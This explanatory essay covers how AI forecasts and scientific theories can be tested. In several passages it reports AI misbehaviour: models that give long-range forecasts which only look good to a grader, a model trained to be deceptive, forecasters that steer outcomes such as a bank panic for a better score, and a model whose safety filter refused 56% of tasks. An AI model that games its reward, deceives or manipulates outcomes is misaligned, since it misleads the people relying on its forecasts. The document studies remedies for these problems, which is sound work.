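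Correct forecasts alone don't show that a theory has the causes right, and people usually want a theory in order to change something. An AI could forecast next year's disease rates perfectly from correlations, even if it couldn't identify which treatment would lower them. A randomised experiment tests directly whether a treatment works, because chance alone decides who gets it.

Forecasters with a good record on one subject can also do badly on another, even when the questions take the same form. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. One of Alexander's examples is from summer 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In November 2026, AI helped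 to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so one such surprise doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad. It does shift the odds by a factor of ten toward a forecaster who had said 50%. Many earlier forecasts missed in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, though some experts deny that there is a general problem with forecasts of AI. The forecasters had earned their reputations mostly on questions about politics, economics and world events, and their success on those questions didn't show how far they would underestimate AI.

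## What happens when the answer comes late, never comes, or is changed by the forecast?

Every test described so far compares a prediction with an outcome. But an AI can make many claims whose outcome comes too late to be useful or never comes. The table sorts some examples by when people would learn the answer.

| When people would learn the answer | A claim that an AI might make |
|---|---|
| Within weeks | The central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. |
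| After decades | Two more countries will declare themselves nuclear powers by 2050. |
| Only if someone pays for an experiment | This compound slows Alzheimer's disease. |
| Never, because it concerns something that didn't happen | Closing schools two weeks earlier in 2020 would have saved 20,000 lives. |
| Never, because it is a value judgement | Saving this species matters more than building the dam. |
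| Too late to matter | There is a 2% chance that a pandemic will kill most people this century. |

Nobody can score the claim about schools, because 2020 happened only once, and no observation would settle the claim about the species. The pandemic claim will have an outcome, but that outcome will be nearly useless for judging the forecaster. Suppose one AI gives the catastrophe a 2% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If it happens, few people will be left to compare the forecasts. If the century passes without it, the Bayes factor between them is 0.98/0.9999, or about 0.98, so a hundred years of evidence barely favours the second.

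### Waiting decades for a score

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) give the Brier scores in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

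| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time, but after 25 years the forecasters still did better than someone who knew only how often such changes would happen. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the others.

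This is encouraging but thin evidence. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock's team chose questions about things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons also depends on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, and the specialists scored better because they thought it less likely. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that the specialists were right, because even at a risk of 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one.

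Short-term accuracy doesn't always show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 specialists and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low estimates, so their records can't settle the disagreement over those risks.

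Some forecasts were far off within just three years. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

Checking older forecasts is a poor substitute for waiting for new ones to resolve. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?*, writers who believe in long-range forecasting list past successes, while sceptics list past failures. Testing an AI on old questions also suffers from leakage, since the training data of any recently trained model covers which countries have tested nuclear weapons since 1997.

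A forecast's score cannot guide a decision that must be made before the score arrives. Suppose an AI forecasts that a new kind of nuclear waste store will not leak for 50 years, and a government has to decide next year whether to build it. In 50 years people will know whether the forecast was right, but the waste will already be in the ground. By then they will also be using a different AI, whose own 50-year forecasts will not yet have been tested.

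Delay also makes it harder to train an AI to forecast well. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines a model that developers always reward soon after it answers. They can reward its one-week forecasts for accuracy, but they have to reward its three-month forecasts for looking good to a grader. The model may then give accurate short-term forecasts and long-term ones that only look good, even if it could do better.

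Arun suggests splitting a long forecast into a chain of shorter ones. For a November election, the developers ask the model in October who will win. Before that, they ask it in September what it will answer in October, and in August what it will answer in September. They score the August and September answers against the next month's answer, and the October answer against the election result. A model that expects its later answers to be accurate does best by giving its honest estimate at every step.

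This gives the developers something to score every month, but in August they still can't tell whether the forecast is right. The chain also works only if it ends in a real result that the model expects the developers to use. Without that result, the model could score perfectly by repeating the same arbitrary number.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

If an answer will never come, organisers can compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and ask each person to predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their median is to do the same research and report the result.

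The researchers tested the method on ten questions that did have answers, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases on 30 June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 members of the public to three groups. The first could win a bonus for accuracy, the second for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. On another measure, which scored the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the second group did slightly worse than the first (p = 0.03).

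Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimate how 13 policies, including combinations, would affect US deaths from Covid-19. The researchers judged that the resulting recommendations held up well in hindsight. But nobody can score the estimates, because most of the policies never took effect nationwide in the form the question described.

The method can also reward forecasters for skipping the research. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize if all three give the same number, so they win whether they all do the research and answer 500 million or all skip it and answer zero. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, they can win only by doing it too.

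The method also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that others lack, which is a more serious problem for testing AI. Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language does better to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

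Larger teams won't help if the AI knows something that no person would find. Suppose it considers an event 90% likely but expects a human panel's median to be 30%. If its penalty is the squared distance from the median, it expects a penalty of zero for reporting 30% and 0.36 for reporting 90%. It would do best as a human simulator, which reports the conclusions people would have reached themselves. The 2021 experiment could not reveal this problem, because everyone had access to much the same information about oil prices and Covid cases.

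Peer prediction doesn't require the forecasters to agree. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, one model answers a question and a separate "expert" model uses that answer to predict what a third model will answer. The first model's score is

ln P(third model's answer | first model's answer) − ln P(third model's answer),

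where P is the expert's probability. If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the third model's answer from 50% to 80%, the first model scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the score is −0.92.

Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models have the same prior expectations about each other's answers, none can increase its reward by being the only one to lie, and no other stable arrangement gives higher rewards on average than all of them being honest. They also prove an approximate version for models with different expectations, if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

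The expert can be much weaker than the models it assesses. Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it on peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. A language model that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

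This is good evidence that a weak examiner can encourage a stronger model to report what it believes, but that belief can still be false. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, each model's answer would help predict the others', and the mistake would earn a high score. If only one model had discovered the truth, it could score worse than the rest.

Prediction markets can also do without an outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that may close at random after any forecast and pays nearly all its traders according to how well they predicted the final one. The paper's reasoning is that a later trader has seen more information and can stand in for the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) presents a sceptical view, discussing a market on whether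 scientific findings would replicate that the researchers eventually settled using its own final prices. The market had predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but its traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so its success is weak evidence of how well markets work when traders know that no result is coming.

### Consistent and wrong

People can also check an AI's answers against each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes tests for contradictions in tasks where nobody could easily judge whether an answer was right. The tests found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which a sports record got worse over time, which is impossible.

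In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a score based on betting. Suppose an AI gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. If it has to buy bets at those prices, a trader can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so the AI loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. The larger the profit a trader can guarantee, the less consistent the forecasts.

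Paleka and colleagues tested language models with ten consistency rules. Models with more consistent forecasts generally had better Brier scores, and for some rules about conditional probabilities the correlation exceeded 0.9. Other rules gave little indication of accuracy. Organisers can calculate a consistency score immediately, even for distant events, and the researchers published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

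Consistency checks suit long-range risks because people often misjudge how risk adds up over time. If the risk of a nuclear war is 1% every year, and each year is independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An AI that gives 1% for each year and 5% for the century is being inconsistent unless it has a reason to think the risks in different years are closely linked.

But forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Suppose an AI is convinced that a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time. It gives tails 10%, two heads in a row 81%, and at least one head in two flips 99%. These probabilities are consistent, so no trader can guarantee a profit from them. Yet the AI's expected Brier score on each flip is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for someone who answers 50%. An AI that lied could also pass a consistency check by keeping its lies consistent with one another.

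Consistency may also stop correlating with accuracy once someone trains or adjusts a model to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts until a trader could no longer profit from them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules the program used, but not under other rules, and they were no more accurate.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

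A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a respected AI publishes a high probability of a bank run, some customers will read the forecast and withdraw their money. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for such cases, called performative prediction. They call a prediction stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, and optimal if no other prediction would score better when each is judged on the outcomes it would bring about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply these ideas to probability forecasts.

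Suppose that announcing a probability p of a bank run makes the true probability

q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

An announcement of 10% then makes the true probability 18%, and an announcement of 90% makes it 82%. Only p = 0.5 gives q = p, so 50% is the only forecast that is still right after people have read it. Putting q into the formula for the expected Brier score gives

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)².

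| Announced probability | True probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast of the bank run gets the worst score. Forecasts of 0% and 100% tie for the best score, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to prefer either, although announcing 0% makes a run unlikely and announcing 100% makes it almost certain. The usual proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

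Calibration doesn't solve the problem, because the 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated and still gets the worst score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can pass a very broad family of calibration checks and still get the worst possible score.

In other cases a forecaster can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose a bank's customers ignore any forecast of a run below 50%, which leaves the chance of a run at 30%, but panic at anything higher, which raises it to 95%. Published forecasts of 30% and 95% would then both be accurate, and anyone who later checked the forecaster's record would find nothing wrong with either. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, so the forecaster can expect a better score by starting the panic.

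Oesterheld and colleagues show that such problems are normal. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast differs from the only accurate one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the two almost never match unless the best-scoring forecast is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

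When a forecast can change the outcome of a yes-or-no question, some scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. But under those rules, the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy.

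Developers can avoid the incentive by training an AI without rewarding it for its influence. They can publish a forecast, see how often the event then happens, and adjust the next forecast towards that frequency. In the bank example, the forecasts would go from 10% to 18%, then 24.4%, and eventually 50%. Where several forecasts would be accurate, the result depends on where the process starts, not on which forecast scores best. The process could still end in the panic, but the AI would have no incentive to seek it.

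A theory can also come true because people use it. The Black–Scholes–Merton model prices options, which give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo showing that traders used the model and their trading moved market prices towards the prices it gave. An AI's theory of financial markets could pass a test in the same way, even though its predictions would have failed if nobody had read them.

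Some forecasts are useful because they prompt people to prevent the predicted event. If an AI warns that a dam will probably fail and engineers repair it in time, the forecast gets a bad score. In some cases, no forecast the AI announces can be accurate. This would happen if the engineers repaired the dam only when the announced risk was above 20%, and repairs cut the true risk from 50% to 1%.

### What the remedies give up

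The simplest remedy is to seal every forecast until the outcome is known. This gives a clean test of the forecaster, but nobody can use the forecasts in the meantime. That matters little if people only want to test a theory, but it is a serious loss if they need a warning that a dam may fail.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a compromise called the counterfactual oracle, an AI that answers as if nobody will read its answer. A separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains. If the developers reward the AI only for its accuracy on the erased answers, it has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

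The drawback is that the forecasts describe a world in which nobody has read them. In the bank example, suppose the risk of a run is 10% without any forecast. The oracle announces 10%, but once people read the forecast, the risk rises to 18%. For the dam, however, the engineers need a forecast of what will happen without a warning. As with conditional forecasts, the organisers also need many questions, because they can score only the few answers that the mechanism erases. When an answer is erased, people have to act without it, which could be unacceptable if a dam is at risk.

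Competition between forecasters can remove the incentive to steer a decision without hiding anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers experts who forecast the results of each option open to a decision-maker. A single expert scored on accuracy has a reason to steer the decision towards the option that is easiest to predict. The paper proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that each gains only what the others lose. An easier question then helps them all equally, so none benefits from steering. In experiments in a simple simulated environment, training forecasters this way improved their accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

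The same idea works in the bank example. Suppose two forecasters announce p₁ and p₂, customers respond to the average, and each forecaster's reward is the rival's Brier score minus their own. The first forecaster's expected reward is

0.2 × [(p₂ − 0.5)² − (p₁ − 0.5)²].

The first forecaster can control only p₁, and the best choice is 0.5 whatever the rival does. This is the accurate forecast, which was previously the worst choice.

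The forecasters must not cooperate, though, which could be hard to ensure with two copies of the same AI. They also need similar knowledge. A forecaster who knows much more than its rival about one option would gain by steering the decision towards it, and a superhuman AI might have no equal to compete with. When more than one forecast would turn out accurate if made, competition removes the reward for predicting the panic, but a forecaster could still predict it.

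*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead combines audits with a class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation. Audits are less promising for a superhuman AI, since auditors may not be able to recognise what it is doing.

Organisers can also ask only about outcomes that readers can't affect, such as the path of a comet or the structure of a protein that a laboratory has already measured. Then the ordinary scoring rules work again, and everyone can read the forecasts. This restriction barely limits tests of most theories in physics or chemistry, but it excludes elections, markets, epidemics and most decisions on which people would want an AI's advice. Even on the remaining questions, an AI that can trade shares or run laboratory equipment may be able to make its own predictions come true, so the organisers would also have to restrict what it does until the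 question resolves.

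## How could an AI's scientific theory be put to a blind test?

Laboratory experiments avoid many of the problems with long-range and self-fulfilling forecasts. Many produce results within weeks, and a forecast doesn't change how a molecule behaves. Several research teams have tested how well AI can predict their outcomes.

### Predicting experiments

One of the earliest tests was BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, with a substantially different result. Language models and 171 human experts then tried to pick the original. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the experts 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

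The journal had already published the abstracts, so the models might have seen some of them in training. Luo and colleagues found no sign of this. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which had less time to enter the training data. But a high score doesn't require anything like a scientist's understanding. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench.

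*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States. GPT-4 simulated how a cross-section of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the researchers compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Across 476 effects the correlation was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. It remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. However, the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation can't reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

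Survey experiments often resemble earlier ones, which may have helped AI models predict their results. Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), an AI system predicted whether unpublished ideas for improving language models had beaten the standard method. It was right in 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

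*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger test. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to help and half to harm. Five models then predicted the effect of each change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction correctly for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects, the opposite of GPT-4's mistake with surveys. The eight tasks came from old public competitions, so the models may have read about techniques that did well in them.

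Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a harder task in *Science Prediction Universe*. The agents received details of a group of laboratory experiments, such as a chemical reaction run with 13 different additives, and had to rank the experiments by their measured results. They had up to eight hours and could search the web and run simulations. A separate grading program held the answers. Of the 116 tasks, 100 came from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments.

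On the published experiments, the best of 13 set-ups had an average rank correlation of 0.478 with the measurements. On the unpublished ones, 12 of the 13 did significantly better than chance, but their accuracy depended heavily on the question. Every set-up scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct, and between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand. Evidently, a set-up can predict one property of a liquid well and still fail to predict another property of the same liquid.

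The agents' rankings also correlated more strongly with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Agreement among AI systems is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment. Many agents relied on the same simple trends or simulated a quantity that was easy to calculate but did not determine the result.

A prediction is prospective if nobody has yet measured the result. Tu and colleagues describe their unpublished experiments as prospective, but laboratories had finished them before the agents made their predictions. The machine-learning studies likewise used results that researchers already had. These tests were blind, which is enough to rule out copying if the results stayed secret. But people who knew the results chose the questions, and their choice can reveal something about the results, as with Maher's experimenter who tossed the coin in private.

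### Blind contests outside protein structure

AIntibody, an antibody design contest, is prospective because the molecules do not exist until the entrants design them. Teams submit amino acid sequences, and the organisers have the proteins made. *Nature Biotechnology* had published the full results by August 2026, when the winning company, Aureka (2026), announced that its AI design had surpassed the best experimental result. The company has an interest in presenting its win this way.

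A design contest also tests something different from a prediction contest. If a team submits ten designs and each has a 20% chance of working, at least one will work 89% of the time. One excellent antibody is useful to a drug company, but it is weak evidence for the theory used to design it unless the organisers also count the failures. They could also ask each team to predict how strongly each of its designs will bind.

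*Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* describes a contest in autumn 2025 in which 113 teams predicted five properties that affect whether an antibody can become a drug, such as how well it withstands heat. Teams could train their programs on 246 antibodies with public measurements. The organisers then tested the programs on 80 other antibodies whose measurements they had withheld. Programs that did well on the public antibodies consistently did worse on the hidden ones, which is a sign of overfitting.

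Chemists have run similar blind tests of crystal structure predictions since 1999. Entrants receive a molecule's chemical structure and predict how copies of it pack together in a crystal, before the organisers reveal the measured structure. Many molecules can form more than one crystal structure, so a prediction that matches none of the known forms may be wrong or may describe a form that nobody has made yet.

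Mathematicians have adapted the idea to proofs. For *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), 11 mathematicians chose ten problems that they had solved in their own research but not published. They posted encrypted answers online, which hid the answers from entrants while showing that the organisers already had them. They released the readable versions on 13 February 2026.

Even so, the organisers had to take a small risk by sending about 20 questions to AI companies, whose commercial models they used to find out which questions were suitable. The organisers refused permission to train on the conversations, but they say Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. Only the questions could leak this way, since the answers stayed private.

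The first round had no formal grading. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped the AI. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) and the Harvard account describe how the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees for the next round. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right.

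The rules for the third round, in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), allowed each system one attempt per problem. Referees did not know which system had written a solution. The organisers also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that the best system had solved nine problems at a total cost of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that system uses, solved seven on its own for $36. A system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none.

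Thirty referees spent two days grading the five systems' answers, which is about 60 days of expert work for at most 50 solutions. Checking the answers probably cost more than producing them.

### Rerunning history

Researchers could also test an AI on past discoveries by training a model only on texts from before a chosen year. For example, they could ask a model trained only on texts written up to 1900 to explain Mercury's orbit, then compare its answer with general relativity. Some research groups have already trained small models this way, including some trained only on texts from before the First World War.

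Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage, through material a model looks up and through its training data. A date-limited model with no access to the web should avoid both, but keeping later knowledge out of millions of old texts is difficult. For example, a library may list a 1950 reprint of an 1890 textbook under 1890, although the new preface discusses relativity. Developers also have to teach the model to answer questions, and examples written by modern people or AI systems can introduce modern ideas. Even a little leakage matters, since Zhang and Stadie found that a single document stating the outcome improved a model's forecasts.

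The testers also know the right answer, which no training cutoff can change. If they ask whether gravity might bend light, they point the model towards the idea. If the model writes 1,000 theories and a physicist picks out the one that resembles Einstein's, much of the success comes from the physicist's knowledge. The testers should therefore fix their questions in advance, use the same wording for true and false ideas, and score every theory the model produces.

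A model trained only on the writing of past centuries also has much less to learn from than a current one, so researchers could learn little about current systems from its failures. Its successes would show that such a model can discover something true, but not whether a new theory from another AI is correct. Date-limited models may be more useful for checking how well a blind test works than for judging an AI. Researchers could put 1,000 of such a model's theories through a proposed blind test, using experiments from just after its training cutoff, and count how many of the passing theories still look right today.

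### A protocol for one theory

None of these contests combines a theory submitted by an AI with tests that an opponent chooses and an outside laboratory runs. The protocol below takes features from the contests, tournaments and registries described so far, but nobody has tried it as a whole. The theory in it is a made-up example.

An AI produces a theory of how pairs of antibiotics slow the growth of a harmless laboratory bacterium. No biologist can follow its 40 pages of equations, but they give a growth rate for each of the 1,770 possible pairs of 60 antibiotics. The main alternative is a simple rule that multiplies the two drugs' separate effects. If one drug cuts growth to 40% of normal and another cuts it to 50%, the two together should cut it to 20%. The AI's theory agrees with this rule for most pairs, but for some it predicts that the drugs interfere with each other and leave growth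 at, say, 35% instead of 20%.

**Sealing the predictions.** The developers put the theory and all 1,770 predictions in one file and publish the file's hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but the slightest change gives a completely different one. With a common method called SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. When the developers later release the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

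If a file contained only "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so the developers add a long random string before hashing. The hash shows that the predictions existed by a certain date, but the developers could still have known the results. The laboratory starts its experiments only after the hash is published, to prevent the developers from preregistering a study whose results they already know.

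The file has to contain the theory as well as the predictions. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) used a similar order, collecting theories and predictions about racial and gender inequality from people and AI systems before showing them the evidence. In the blind test, a separate system that hasn't seen the predictions also derives them from the written theory, so that the AI can't get its forecasts from one source and its explanation from another.

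**Logging every entry.** Someone could publish the hashes of 1,024 different files and later open only the one that turned out right. To prevent this, a public registry numbers every entry and publishes all of them when the test ends. A file that its owner refuses to open counts as a failure. This also addresses registered studies that are never published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes the same problem in mathematics, where people announce the problems AI solves but not the ones it fails to solve, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Developers don't need to register theories they discarded before sealing their entries, because the test results did not exist yet and could not have guided the choice.

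The registry also needs a rule for missing answers, set before the results are known, because organisers who choose the rule afterwards can choose the winner. In *Science Prediction Universe*, a safety filter led Claude Opus 5.5 to refuse 56% of the published tasks as possible biological risks. Opus 5.5 came first when Tu and colleagues left out the refusals, and twelfth of 13 when they scored every run without a valid answer as −1.

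The developers show the sealed file to a sceptic, who picks the 40 pairs on which the theory and the multiplication rule disagree most. This prevents pre-hacking, since the AI no longer chooses the experiments, and the theory gets no credit for predictions the rule would also have made. A public lottery picks another 20 pairs, because pairs chosen for disagreement can't show how accurate the theory is on ordinary ones. The drugs and doses the theory covers have to be fixed in advance, so that the sceptic can't choose a test outside its scope.

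Choosing disputed cases also saves a great deal of work. If measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation s, and the two predictions differ by d, each test adds on average

d² / (2s²)

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of whichever is correct. With a scatter of 5 percentage points and a disagreement of 10, each test adds 2, so two or three tests are enough on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the predictions differ by only 2 points, this takes about 58 tests. The sceptic still needs more than three pairs, because the theory might be right about a few drugs and wrong about the rest.

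A laboratory with no stake in the result grows the bacteria from samples marked only with code numbers. The staff don't know what anyone predicted, so they can't favour the theory when they decide whether to exclude a contaminated dish. They follow exclusion rules that the sceptic and the developers agreed beforehand, and a second laboratory repeats some of the tests. Using independent laboratories addresses the weakness of ordinary preregistration, in which the theorist also collects the data. The AI has no access to either laboratory's equipment, so it can't make its own predictions come true.

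The laboratory publishes a hash of its data before anyone outside the test sees the predictions. Neither side can then adjust its file to match the other's. Without this step, a laboratory that secretly learned the predictions could alter its data to help or harm the theory.

The scorers compare the theory's predictions with raw measurements of each culture's cloudiness, which an instrument records every few minutes as the bacteria multiply. Biologists often label each pair of drugs as cooperating or interfering, but the scorers don't use these labels because they depend on where someone draws the line. The sealed file must say how to turn a predicted growth rate into predicted readings. As with the CASP protein whose published structure was wrong, a result that contradicts the theory could come from a mistake in interpreting the data, and the raw readings let other people look for one. The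 repeated tests show how closely even a perfect prediction could match the readings.

If the theory wins clearly on both sets of pairs, people have good reason to use it for other pairs of these 60 drugs in this bacterium. They need new tests before relying on it for other bacteria or for patients.

### How many theories could laboratories test?

Scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking what AI produces. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the biggest question that the coming wave of AI-generated ideas raises for policymakers and science funders.

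The antibiotic example shows the rough scale. The figures in this table are assumptions for a field where experiments are cheap and quick.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Theories that AI systems propose | 1,000 a month |
| Tests per theory | 60 |
| Cost per test | $500 |
| Capacity of one laboratory | 600 tests a month |

Testing every theory would take 100 laboratories running 60,000 tests a month, at a monthly cost of $30 million, or $30,000 per theory. A single laboratory could test ten theories a month, leaving 11,880 untested after a year. By comparison, the most expensive set-up in *Science Prediction Universe* cost an average of about $66 per task to run.

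Organisers can reduce the work by dropping bad theories early. If 20 of the 1,000 theories are right, and a first round of five tests passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, 68 theories remain. Giving each of these the other 55 tests brings the total to 8,740 tests, about 85% fewer than if every theory had all 60. Fifteen laboratories could do that in a month.

With so many theories, some wrong ones will pass by luck. If the organisers accept any theory that reaches odds of 100 to 1 against a correct rival, up to about ten of the 980 wrong ones could pass, alongside the 20 right ones. Requiring odds of 100,000 to 1 would almost certainly exclude all the wrong ones. If each test adds 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds, this stricter threshold takes only three or four more tests per theory. Most of the work comes from the number of theories to be tested.

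Testing takes much more work in other fields. In the 2025 study of unpublished AI ideas, expert researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours testing each idea. At that rate, testing 1,000 ideas a month would take about 650 people working full-time. AI systems can now run many such experiments themselves, as they did for Bansal and colleagues, but then the theorist is also the tester again unless a different system runs them. In medicine and ecology, the wait for results is often a bigger problem than the amount of work. A claim that a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes years to test, however many laboratories take part.

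Someone therefore has to decide which theories to test first. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing how plausible a hypothesis is, how much it would cost to test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. AI predictions can help. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest achieves, on average, about 70% of the gain of the best available idea.

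But the AI systems that rank the theories may share blind spots, as the agents in *Science Prediction Universe* apparently did. They would then give low priority to a correct theory that contradicts what they all expect, which is the kind of theory people would most want from a superhuman AI. Organisers could guard against this by reserving, say, a tenth of their tests for theories chosen at random.

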